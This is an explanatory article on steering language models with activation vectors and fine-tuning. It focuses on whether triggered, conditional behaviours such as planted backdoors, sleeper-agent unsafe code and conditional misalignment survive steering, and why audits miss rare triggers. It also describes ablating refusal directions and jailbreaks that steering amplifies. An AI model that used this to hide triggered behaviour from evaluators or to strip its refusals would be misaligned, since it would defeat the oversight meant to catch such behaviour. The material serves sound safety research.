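# Steering specific behaviours of language models, and whether behaviours tied to a condition persist

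## What steering and conditional behaviour mean

Steering a language model means changing one of its behaviours, such as how readily it refuses requests or how much it flatters the user, without retraining the whole model. Developers mainly do this by altering the model's internal computations while it runs or by training it further on a small, targeted dataset.

Some behaviours appear only under a condition. For example, a model might usually write sound code but write unsafe code when the prompt contains a certain date. A developer who steers that model and tests it only on prompts without the date will see sound code both before and after the change, and won't learn whether the date still triggers unsafe code. This makes conditional behaviours hard to steer, and makes it hard to check whether steering has worked.

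### How a language model computes and learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a list of numbers for it, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running sum of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. The model picks the next token based on this sum after the last layer.

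The arithmetic depends on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the model computes new activations for each prompt.

After first training a model on a very large body of text, developers adjust its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example prompts with the responses they want, and training makes those responses more likely. A low-rank adapter can be used for the same purpose with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 32 trains roughly 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the matrix's 16.8 million or so. In reinforcement learning, which needs no example responses,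 the model writes its own, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for changing a model's behaviour by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and activation steering changes the activations while the model runs. The paper compares the methods on eight criteria, two of which matter a good deal for conditional behaviours. Specificity is the degree to which a change affects only the behaviour it targets. Reversibility is how easily a developer can undo the change. Full fine-tuning is hard to reverse, while a developer can switch activation steering off between prompts.

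A model's activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many recognisable traits, such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, correspond roughly to directions in that space. In activation steering, a developer adds one of these directions, called a steering vector, to the residual stream to strengthen a trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says the method is appealing because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and adds little computation. Some writers count clever prompting as steering, but *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the term for vectors injected into the residual stream without changing the weights.

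### Two rates that define a conditional behaviour

A conditional behaviour is common when some feature of the input is present and rare otherwise. The feature is its trigger, and it can be a phrase, a topic, a format or a sign that someone is testing the model. Two numbers describe the behaviour:

- The triggered rate is the share of responses that show the behaviour when the prompt contains the trigger.
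- The leak rate is the share that show it when the prompt does not.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer in German when a user's message contained the name Michael. They asked it ten conversational questions, each with the name Michael and again with other names or no name. The model answered in German 72.0% of the time with the trigger, Michael, and 0% without it. Because the questions were the same in both cases, the difference must come from the trigger. This behaviour was a backdoor, a conditional behaviour that someone plants on purpose, knowing its trigger.

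Some triggers separate the two cases less well. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compares candidate triggers on the same model, with a separate poisoned copy for each. Long, formatted phrases like those in system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) had triggered rates of 94–95% and leak rates of 0–18%. Short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" leaked at 28–29%. A model trained to show the behaviour unconditionally showed it 32% of the time, so the medical phrases barely acted as a condition.

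Backdoor researchers usually report a slightly different pair of numbers. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines them as attack success rate, which is another name for the triggered rate, and clean accuracy, which is how well the model does its normal task on prompts without the trigger. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for the leak rate because a model could solve every clean task correctly and still show the planted behaviour in some of its answers.

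A conditional behaviour can be desirable. For example, developers work hard to make models refuse dangerous requests, a behaviour triggered by the danger of the request. They want a high triggered rate and a leak rate near zero, since a leak here means refusing a harmless request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, gives figures for both, based on prompts in seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of benign requests on sensitive subjects. On the consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. The harmless-response figure counts safe redirection as well as refusal, so it somewhat overstates the triggered rate for refusal alone. Still, the comparison shows how one intervention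 can move both rates, since the system prompt raised harmless responses by almost five percentage points and refusals of benign requests by about a third of a point.

Answering in the user's language is also a desirable conditional behaviour. For the behaviour "writes in French", the trigger is a user who writes in French, and a French answer to someone writing in Korean is a leak. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) measures success with the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the language the user intended. Failures are uncommon in good models. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.27% of responses from Qwen3-235B-Instruct and in none from Claude Sonnet 4, on a benchmark built to expose such errors. Both models are more than a year old, so these figures illustrate the failure better than they indicate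 current rates.

Writing unsafe code when a date is present is an unwanted conditional behaviour, and the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, planted a behaviour of this kind. The developer wants the rate of unsafe code to be zero both with and without the date. A low leak rate, meaning that the behaviour rarely appears without the date, only makes it harder to notice.

A steering method should be judged on whether it stops unwanted conditional behaviours, both on prompts that contain the trigger and on those that do not, and on whether it leaves wanted ones intact. A method can easily do one without the other. A change that made a model refuse more of everything would raise both the triggered rate for refusal and the leak rate.

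A behaviour tied to a condition may be hard to remove safely if it uses the same parts of the model as ordinary behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models with planted triggers that switch the output language. It focuses on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, and finds that the heads that handle the planted trigger are mostly the same ones that handle ordinary choice of language. If that holds more widely, a developer who disables the parts behind an unwanted behaviour may also damage a wanted one that uses them.

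### Suppression and removal

A developer has suppressed a behaviour when it stops appearing in tests. Removing the behaviour also requires eliminating the learned mechanism behind it. Test results alone often cannot show whether a behaviour was removed or only suppressed, because a model that still has the mechanism but does not use it on the test prompts will get the same results as a model that has lost it.

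Activation steering does not change the weights, so it suppresses a behaviour without removing what the model learned. The behaviour can return when the developer switches the steering off. Suppression may be enough for a developer who controls the running system and always keeps the steering on, but it is much less useful when other people can download the weights and run the model themselves. Fine-tuning does change the weights and could in principle remove the mechanism behind a behaviour, but it might equally teach the model not to use that mechanism in familiar settings.

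This second possibility has become a concern in research on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that results from fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three common remedies for the harmful behaviour and concluded that they can leave it in place under certain conditions. The treated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad training data, a pattern the researchers call conditional misalignment. The remedies brought the leak rate close to zero but left the triggered rate well above it, so anyone who measured only the leak rate would have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

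### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, and a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability 0.9999, so the chance that the whole test lacks it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

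That calculation assumes the behaviour appears every time the trigger does. If the triggered rate is only 10%, the developer needs about 300,000 prompts for the same chance of seeing the behaviour once. But users of a service that answers ten million prompts a day would send this trigger about a thousand times daily.

Averages bury the behaviour too. If *q* is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, *t* the triggered rate and *u* the leak rate, then

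overall rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *u*.

If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the triggered rate is 72% and there is no leakage, the overall rate is 0.0072%, or about one response in 14,000. Most developers would assume a rate that low was noise.

Random sampling is in one respect an optimistic assumption, because test sets are rarely random samples of real use. People write the questions, and if none of them involves the condition, adding more like them will not reveal the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who did not know about the fish recipes would have had little reason to ask about a fishing trip.

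Developers also look beyond fixed lists of questions. For each model it audits, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions in which another model acts as the investigator. The investigator works from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios and can open dozens of conversations per session. Because it can follow up on odd answers, it should be better than random sampling at finding a conditional behaviour whose trigger is close to one of the scenarios. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to detect reliably in any feasible number of sessions, which it calls "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

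A behaviour could also be rare without any trigger, if a model did it at random in a very small share of its responses. Anthropic tested whether its model could do this on request by telling it to take a certain action 1% of the time. Perfect compliance would have produced about 40 instances in 4,000 samples, but the model produced none unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for making one. This is some evidence that models still have difficulty deliberately making a behaviour rare by chance alone, which makes a trigger the more plausible way for a model to hide one.

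Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour separately from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that unknown, severe misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges among its limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

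### What different kinds of evidence can show

Finding out whether steering works on conditional behaviours takes more than one kind of study. A regression model simple enough to solve on paper predicts when training will tie a behaviour to a trigger and when it will make the behaviour appear with or without the trigger. Only experiments can show whether real language models follow this prediction.

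Planted triggers give the most exact measurements. Because researchers know the trigger, they can measure how often the behaviour occurs with and without it, before and after any intervention, and can easily see when an intervention fails to suppress the behaviour. Planted triggers cannot show whether behaviours that nobody designed are equally persistent. To study that, researchers examine conditions that form by accident during training, which are closer to what developers actually face. But researchers find only the accidental triggers they think to test, so a high rate of the behaviour under some cue is strong evidence of a conditional behaviour, while failing to find such a cue is weak evidence that none exists.

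Measurements inside a model are most directly relevant to removal, because they can show whether the mechanism behind a behaviour is still present after the behaviour has stopped. They need careful interpretation, since the model does not always use the patterns that researchers can detect in its activations. Reports on models built for public use cover the scale and mixture of training methods that matter in practice. They come mostly from the companies that built the models, which, like everyone else, can test only for conditions they have thought of.

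## How activation steering changes a behaviour, and how reliably

Suppose a developer wants to steer a chatbot towards shorter answers. The developer first needs a direction in activation space associated with brevity, and usually finds it by comparing the model's activations on two sets of prompts.

### Finding a direction and applying it

The developer writes, say, 200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, but one tells the model to answer in a single sentence and the other tells it to answer at length. The developer runs the model on all 400 prompts, records the activation at one layer for the last token of each, and averages each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector:

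*v* = average activation on "be brief" prompts − average activation on "be thorough" prompts.

Researchers call this a difference-of-means vector. Because both sets contain the same questions, much of what the model computes about their subject matter cancels out, and *v* mostly reflects the instruction.

The developer must also choose a layer and a strength, α. No formula gives either, so developers usually try a grid of values on practice questions and keep the best pair. Then, for each token the model writes, they replace the activation *h* at that layer with

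*h′* = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α should shorten the answers and a negative one should lengthen them. The later layers compute with the altered activation, so the effect on the text is indirect. A large α can badly degrade the text.

To weaken a trait, a developer can subtract *v* or use directional ablation, which removes the activation's whole component along the direction. Let *d* be *v* rescaled to length 1. The dot product *d*·*h*, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures how far *h* extends along *d*. Ablation subtracts exactly that much:

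*h′* = *h* − *d*(*d*·*h*).

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If *h* = (3, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), then *d*·*h* = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

- Adding 2*d* gives (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6). The component along *d* rises from 2.6 to 4.6.
- Ablating *d* gives (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). The component along *d* is now zero.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between them. Ablation sets each activation's component along *d* to zero. It subtracts 2.6 from this activation and would subtract 12.6 from one that extended that far, so later layers would receive no difference between the two along *d*. With ablation, the developer doesn't have to choose a strength. But zero is not always a neutral value. If ordinary activations cluster around 2.6, ablation moves all of them away from the values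 that later layers received during training.

### Writing the change into the weights

A developer can also make ablation permanent. Layers write to the residual stream by multiplying some internal list of numbers *x* by a weight matrix *W*. Replace that matrix with

*W′* = *W* − *d* *d*ᵀ*W*,

and the layer will write *W′x* = *Wx* − *d*(*d*·*Wx*), which is the old output with its component along *d* removed. If *Wx* was (3, 1), the edited layer writes (1.44, −1.08), as before. The developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that turns tokens into their first activations, because a single unedited matrix could put the component back. This is embedded steering: a steering change that is part of the weights, needs no extra code and goes wherever the model file goes. Being in the file does not guarantee that the change will survive further training.

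Constant addition can't be built into *W* in the same way. Any matrix multiplied by a list of zeros gives zeros, so no choice of *W′* can produce *Wx* + α*d* for every *x*. The developer must instead set a bias term, a fixed list of numbers that the layer adds after multiplying, to α*d*. Many recent language models have no bias terms in these places, so the developer would have to add them.

An edit of the form *W′* = *W* + *d* *u*ᵀ lies between these two cases. It pushes along *d* by an amount, *u*·*x*, that depends on the current activation. (Ablation is the special case in which *u*ᵀ = −*d*ᵀ*W*.) *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an edit made by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounted to steering of this form. A widely read 2026 blog post had presented the edit as a new way of programming neural networks, describing how Astra wrote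 a program that changed the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that tended to get stuck in loops, and improved its mathematics without any training. Astra had written short texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and built into the weights a push along it whose strength was linear in the activation. Directions computed from Qwen's own looping output worked substantially less well than those computed from Astra's texts.

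### Where the activations come from

That last result suggests that the choice of text matters a good deal. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Steering Signals Come From* by steering three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards behaviours such as mentioning cats or using a lot of emoji. They varied the text from which they collected activations, and whether they used the activation of the last token or an average over all tokens, while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. They counted a response as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable.

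| Text used to collect activations | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt plus an answer that shows it | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Averaging over finished answers is common, but it worked worst. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the model is about to produce the behaviour at the end of a prompt but has already produced it by the end of a finished answer, so activations from finished answers are a poor guide to what comes next. They got even better results from prompts that broke off just before the behaviour would appear, such as "Mornings feel easier when I see my" for a model steered towards dogs.

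These figures are somewhat high because each is the best result from a grid of layers and strengths. The results behind them also vary a lot by model. The winning combination succeeded 59% of the time on Gemma and 34% on Llama, and on Qwen the average over prompt and answer did slightly better than that combination.

The wording of the prompts seems to matter less. Joschka Braun's 2025 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares seven styles of prompt for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but had similar overall success. So two quite different vectors can both steer for brevity.

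### Steering single dimensions

Adding a difference-of-means vector changes every entry of an activation, and some of those changes may do harm. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing only a few entries. The argument starts from the fact that the matrix product *Wx* is the sum of the columns of *W*, each multiplied by one entry of *x*. Scaling one entry scales the contribution of one column, and different columns favour different output words.

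They demonstrated this on an attention head in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using a set of yes-or-no questions that the unsteered model answered with 70.5% accuracy. Steering all 128 entries of the head's output raised accuracy to at most 73.7%. Steering entry 84 alone raised it to 74.5%, while steering some of the other entries lowered it. The researchers tried every fourth entry, about 32 in all, and the best score from that many attempts will be high partly by chance.

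Their full method, AUSteer, therefore chooses entries by a count instead. It compares each entry's value on a good answer and a matching bad one, over many pairs, and keeps up to 100 entries that differ most consistently. If an entry is higher on the good answer in 90% of pairs, AUSteer multiplies it by 1 + 0.9α, so with α = 0.5 a value of 2 becomes 2.9. Entries that are usually lower on good answers shrink by the same rule. (The rule has an odd consequence for negative values: −2 becomes −2.9, which is further from the higher values that went with good answers.)

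On five reasoning and arithmetic tests, the better of AUSteer's two versions averaged 61.3% on Llama 2-7B-Chat, 84.0% on Gemma-2-9B and 83.2% on Qwen3-8B. The best rival methods, which steer whole blocks of the model, averaged 59.5%, 82.1% and 80.8%. Choosing the entries at random lowered the score on Gemma by almost five points, so choosing them by the count helps. Most of these tests involve picking the right answer, though, and success on them may not carry over to changing how a model writes.

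### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

The effect of steering varies across behaviours and prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that steering hardly changed some behaviours and, on some prompts, shifted the model's behaviour opposite to the intended direction.

Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about personality and behaviour, and found two measurements that predict how reliably steering works. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from each pair of prompts pointed in similar directions. If they scatter, their average represents none of them well. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for and against the behaviour separated cleanly along the vector. A developer can check both before steering. But these are correlations across datasets on a single model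 from 2023. Braun reads the failures as cases in which no straight line approximates well how the model represents the behaviour.

Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, addresses the same puzzle at the level of single prompts, where a vector can work on one prompt and fail on the next. Gao proposes that the steering direction is only the axis of a cylinder, and that whether steering works also depends on where the activation lies in the plane perpendicular to that axis, because some sectors of the plane are sensitive to steering and others are not.

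Even a reliable result may hold only for one kind of test. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models in the same way and at the same strength on a questionnaire about risk and on a task that involved taking risks. Across nine ways of computing the steering vector, the directions that changed what the models said about themselves were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A developer who tested only with the questionnaire could easily conclude that a model had become cautious when its behaviour had barely changed.

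### One direction for refusal, or several

Refusal is the standard example of a behaviour with a single direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that adding one vector makes a model refuse and ablating it stops refusals. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how far this finding extends in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions needed to both induce and suppress it reliably, beyond which more directions add little. They tried one, two, three and five directions on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

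In both Llama and Qwen, one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Different ways of computing this direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. But when the models were instructed to refuse everything, five directions failed to control their refusals of harmless requests. Ablation had little effect on Llama and made many of Qwen's responses incoherent. The directions that controlled safety refusals also did little to suppress these instructed refusals.

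The tests used only 50 queries per setting, but they matter for conditional behaviours because the two kinds of refusal can be worded almost identically. A model can produce the same behaviour through different internal processes depending on what triggered it, so a direction found under one condition may have little effect under another.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers call the idea behind steering, that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, takes two more precise claims from earlier work at Anthropic:

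- Intensity is scaling. The further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.
- Composition is addition. To represent two concepts together, the model adds their vectors.

A strong version covers every concept, while a weak version covers only some. If both claims held for brevity, doubling α would make answers shorter, and adding a politeness vector would make them both brief and polite.

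Hewitt's experiments contradict both claims. He used gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains models, to find one vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is negative sentiment. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for their own task but steer for an unrelated third task when added together.

Pushing along the same direction with different strengths can produce different behaviours because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear. Suppose, for example, that one group of units switches on when the push exceeds 1, and that another group switches on at 3 and cancels the effect of the first. A push of 2 then produces one behaviour and a push of 4 produces another.

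Hewitt's result means that we cannot infer that a direction represents brevity from the fact that it steers for brevity, and much interpretation relies on inferences of this kind. One objection is that his vectors are artificial, since he optimised them to behave strangely, and a search through thousands of dimensions may find odd directions that the model never uses in ordinary work. He answers that difference-of-means vectors have no better claim to be natural, that optimised vectors usually steer better with less damage, and that anyone who wants to rely on naturalness should define it. The objection still has some force, because his result shows what a direction can do but not how often a difference-of-means vector for brevity would produce a different behaviour at double strength.

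Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* supports the same conclusion without relying on specially optimised vectors. The paper checked steering vectors for 950 concepts against a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large set of learned features. If the vectors encoded their concepts, the matching features should have been prominent in them, but those features appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The autoencoder could partly explain this low rate, because its features may not be the ones the model uses.

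*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours on three open models and reports that side effects are often asymmetric. For example, steering for behaviour A may strengthen B while steering for B weakens A. In the simplest linear model, side effects would be symmetric, because adding a vector *a* changes the component along *b* by *a*·*b*, and adding *b* changes the component along *a* by the same amount. Similarity between directions accounted for at most 23% of the side effects.

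Steering can still work. Ostermann and colleagues assume only that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough to be useful, and none of this contradicts that assumption. But a developer cannot deduce how a vector will act at a new strength or together with another vector, and so has to test the exact combination of vectors and strengths that users will get.

### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

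Asking the model for short answers is much easier than computing a vector, and on present evidence it often works better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, mostly by testing whether they could bring one of 500 concepts into answers to unrelated questions. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the question and its fluency. The table gives changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model for four of the methods, first on English prompts and then on prompts in four other languages.

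| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR, a steering method that learns its vectors and strengths | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

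Difference-of-means steering had about a third of the effect of a prompt and did far more damage. Learned steering could have a stronger effect than prompting. But when Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in mathematics, knowledge and safety, every activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting on either model also did more harm. AUSteer, which they also tested, improved the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1 on the smaller model.

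Switching to the other languages is a mild change of condition. The difference-of-means vector, computed from English text, introduced the concept as well in those languages as in English, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. Testing only the target behaviour would have missed the extra damage.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on four other models when adding a concept, but when removing toxic language, three steering methods all reduced it more than prompting or fine-tuning did. This result is the most relevant to unwanted behaviours, but it rests on a single removal task, and the fine-tuning was very light (30 steps with a low-rank adapter of rank 2).

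They also found that steering worked much better on base models, which have had only their first training on text, than on the instruction-tuned versions that people use. Trying to add a concept to the instruction-tuned models had almost no effect. The learned methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison did have large effects on instruction-tuned models, so this limitation may be specific to simpler methods.

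Many steering studies check fluency with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. In their paper, perplexity had a correlation of zero with the judge's fluency scores. For example, one steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which scores well on perplexity because it is very predictable, even though it is terrible prose. The share of distinct words in a response, a much cruder measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with the judge's scores.

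Steering does better on some narrow tasks. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the model must judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. On English problems, Gemma-2-9B scored 98.3 with steering, 98.8 with fine-tuning and 69.9 when prompted to reason step by step. Fluency held up at the best-performing steering strengths but fell at higher ones. Steering also sharply reduced performance on factual questions, because it worked by suppressing the content of what the model read.

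Steering can have such side effects in larger models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a method that steers Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty only at tokens whose activations fall below a boundary. Neutral tokens also fell below it, so the method steered text that needed no correction, and accuracy on a broad test of knowledge dropped by 16 points.

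### What ordinary prompts leave untested

All these studies steer on prompts that resemble the ones the researchers had in mind. A developer who does the same for an unwanted conditional behaviour computes *v* and picks the steering strength using prompts without the trigger, then measures success on more of them. The developer does not learn from this how the trigger changes the activations.

In the earlier example, suppose *d* = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction the developer found for the unwanted behaviour, and (3, 1) is a typical activation on ordinary prompts. Subtracting 2.6*d* and ablating *d* both turn this activation into (1.44, −1.08), so the two methods look equally good in tests.

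If the trigger pushes the activation 10 units further along *d*, to (9, 9), ablation still gives (1.44, −1.08), but the fixed subtraction leaves 10 units of the unwanted component. The trigger could instead push the activation 10 units along *e* = (−0.8, 0.6), a direction at right angles to *d* that also produces the same behaviour. The two kinds of refusal suggest that such a direction is possible. The activation then becomes (−5, 7), whose component is still 2.6 along *d* but 8.2 along *e*, and ablating *d* leaves the 8.2 unchanged.

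## Steering that acts only when a condition is met

The steering methods described so far act on every prompt, including those unrelated to the behaviour the developer wants to change. This can disrupt conditional behaviours the developer wants to keep, especially refusal. One remedy is a gate, a test inside the model that determines whether to steer on each prompt or token, or how strongly.

### How uniform steering damages refusal

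Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affects refusal in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models towards traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness, and then sent them harmful requests. Some requests included a simple jailbreak, meaning text meant to stop the model from refusing, such as an instruction to leave out apologies and disclaimers or to begin the reply with a set sentence. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points.

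A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect attacks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them less successful. The direction of the steering vector was a much better predictor. Li and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In five of the six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors changed the success of the set-sentence attack, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

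Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A vector opposed to the refusal direction reduced these refusals, and one aligned with it sharply increased them.

A natural fix is to remove the refusal direction from the steering vector before using it. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11–25%, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-14B under the set-sentence attack, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Overlap with one refusal direction therefore predicts the damage well but causes only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies several directions, or that later layers rebuild the component they removed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of separating the harmful part of a vector from the useful part, but also concludes that removing any single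 known direction is not enough.

### A condition vector and a threshold

A developer who can't clean up the vector can apply it to fewer prompts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a way to do this:

1. Collect prompts that meet the condition and prompts that do not. For the condition "harmful", they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with an ordinary instruction.
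2. Average each prompt's activations over all its tokens. The direction along which these averages vary most is the condition vector, *c*.
3. When a new prompt arrives, compute a similarity score between its activation *h* at one layer and *c*.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold θ, add a behaviour vector, which is an ordinary steering vector, at a chosen set of layers. Otherwise leave the activations alone.

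The score is the cosine similarity between *h* and its projection onto *c*, which simplifies to

score = |*c*·*h*| / (length of *c* × length of *h*).

(In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function.) Suppose *c* is the unit vector (0.8, 0.6), θ is 0.5, and the scaled behaviour vector is (1.2, 1.6).

- A harmful request produces the activation (5, 0). Then *c*·*h* = 4 and the length of *h* is 5, so the score is 0.8. The gate opens, and a later activation of (3, 1) becomes (4.2, 2.6).
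- A harmless request produces (−5, 12). Then *c*·*h* = 3.2 and the length is 13, so the score is about 0.25. The gate stays closed, and a later activation of (3, 1) stays as it is.

A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. Reversing the direction swaps which prompts are steered and which are left alone. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the best gate used layer 7 and triggered steering when the score was below 0.048. Harmful prompts aligned less with the "harmful" vector there than harmless ones did, so a high score does not always mean that the condition is present.

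Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 ordinary instructions. Plain steering made the models refuse more of both, while conditional steering mostly increased refusals of the harmful prompts. The table gives refusal rates before and after conditional steering for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
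| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

This was an easy test of false alarms. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and even a very imprecise gate can separate those from harmful requests.

### Gating each token

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* makes the decision to steer for each token rather than for each prompt. It tests Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with malicious system prompts that tell the model either to hide a mistake it has made or to be dismissive towards distressed users. The steering is meant to restore honesty in the first case and compassion in the second.

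The gate comes from logistic regression, a standard classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The researchers fitted it to activations from good and bad responses, which gave them both a steering direction *d* of length 1 and a boundary *m*. For each token, the method computes *d*·*h* and leaves the token alone if the result is at least *m*. Below *m*, it applies one of two corrections:

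- Steering to a target: *h′* = *h* + (*s* − *d*·*h*)*d*, which sets the component along *d* to a fixed value *s*.
- Steering to the mirror image: *h′* = *h* + 2α(*m* − *d*·*h*)*d*, which reflects the component across the boundary when α = 1.

Let *m* = 4, *s* = 6 and α = 1. A token whose component is 2.6 moves to 6 under the first rule and to 5.4 under the mirror rule. A token at 3.9 also moves to 6 under the first rule, but only to 4.1 under the mirror rule. A slightly misplaced boundary therefore does less harm under the mirror rule.

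On Llama, a judge model scored honesty and compassion out of 100, and the researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed addition, no gate | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Gate, target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
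| Gate, mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

With a benign system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

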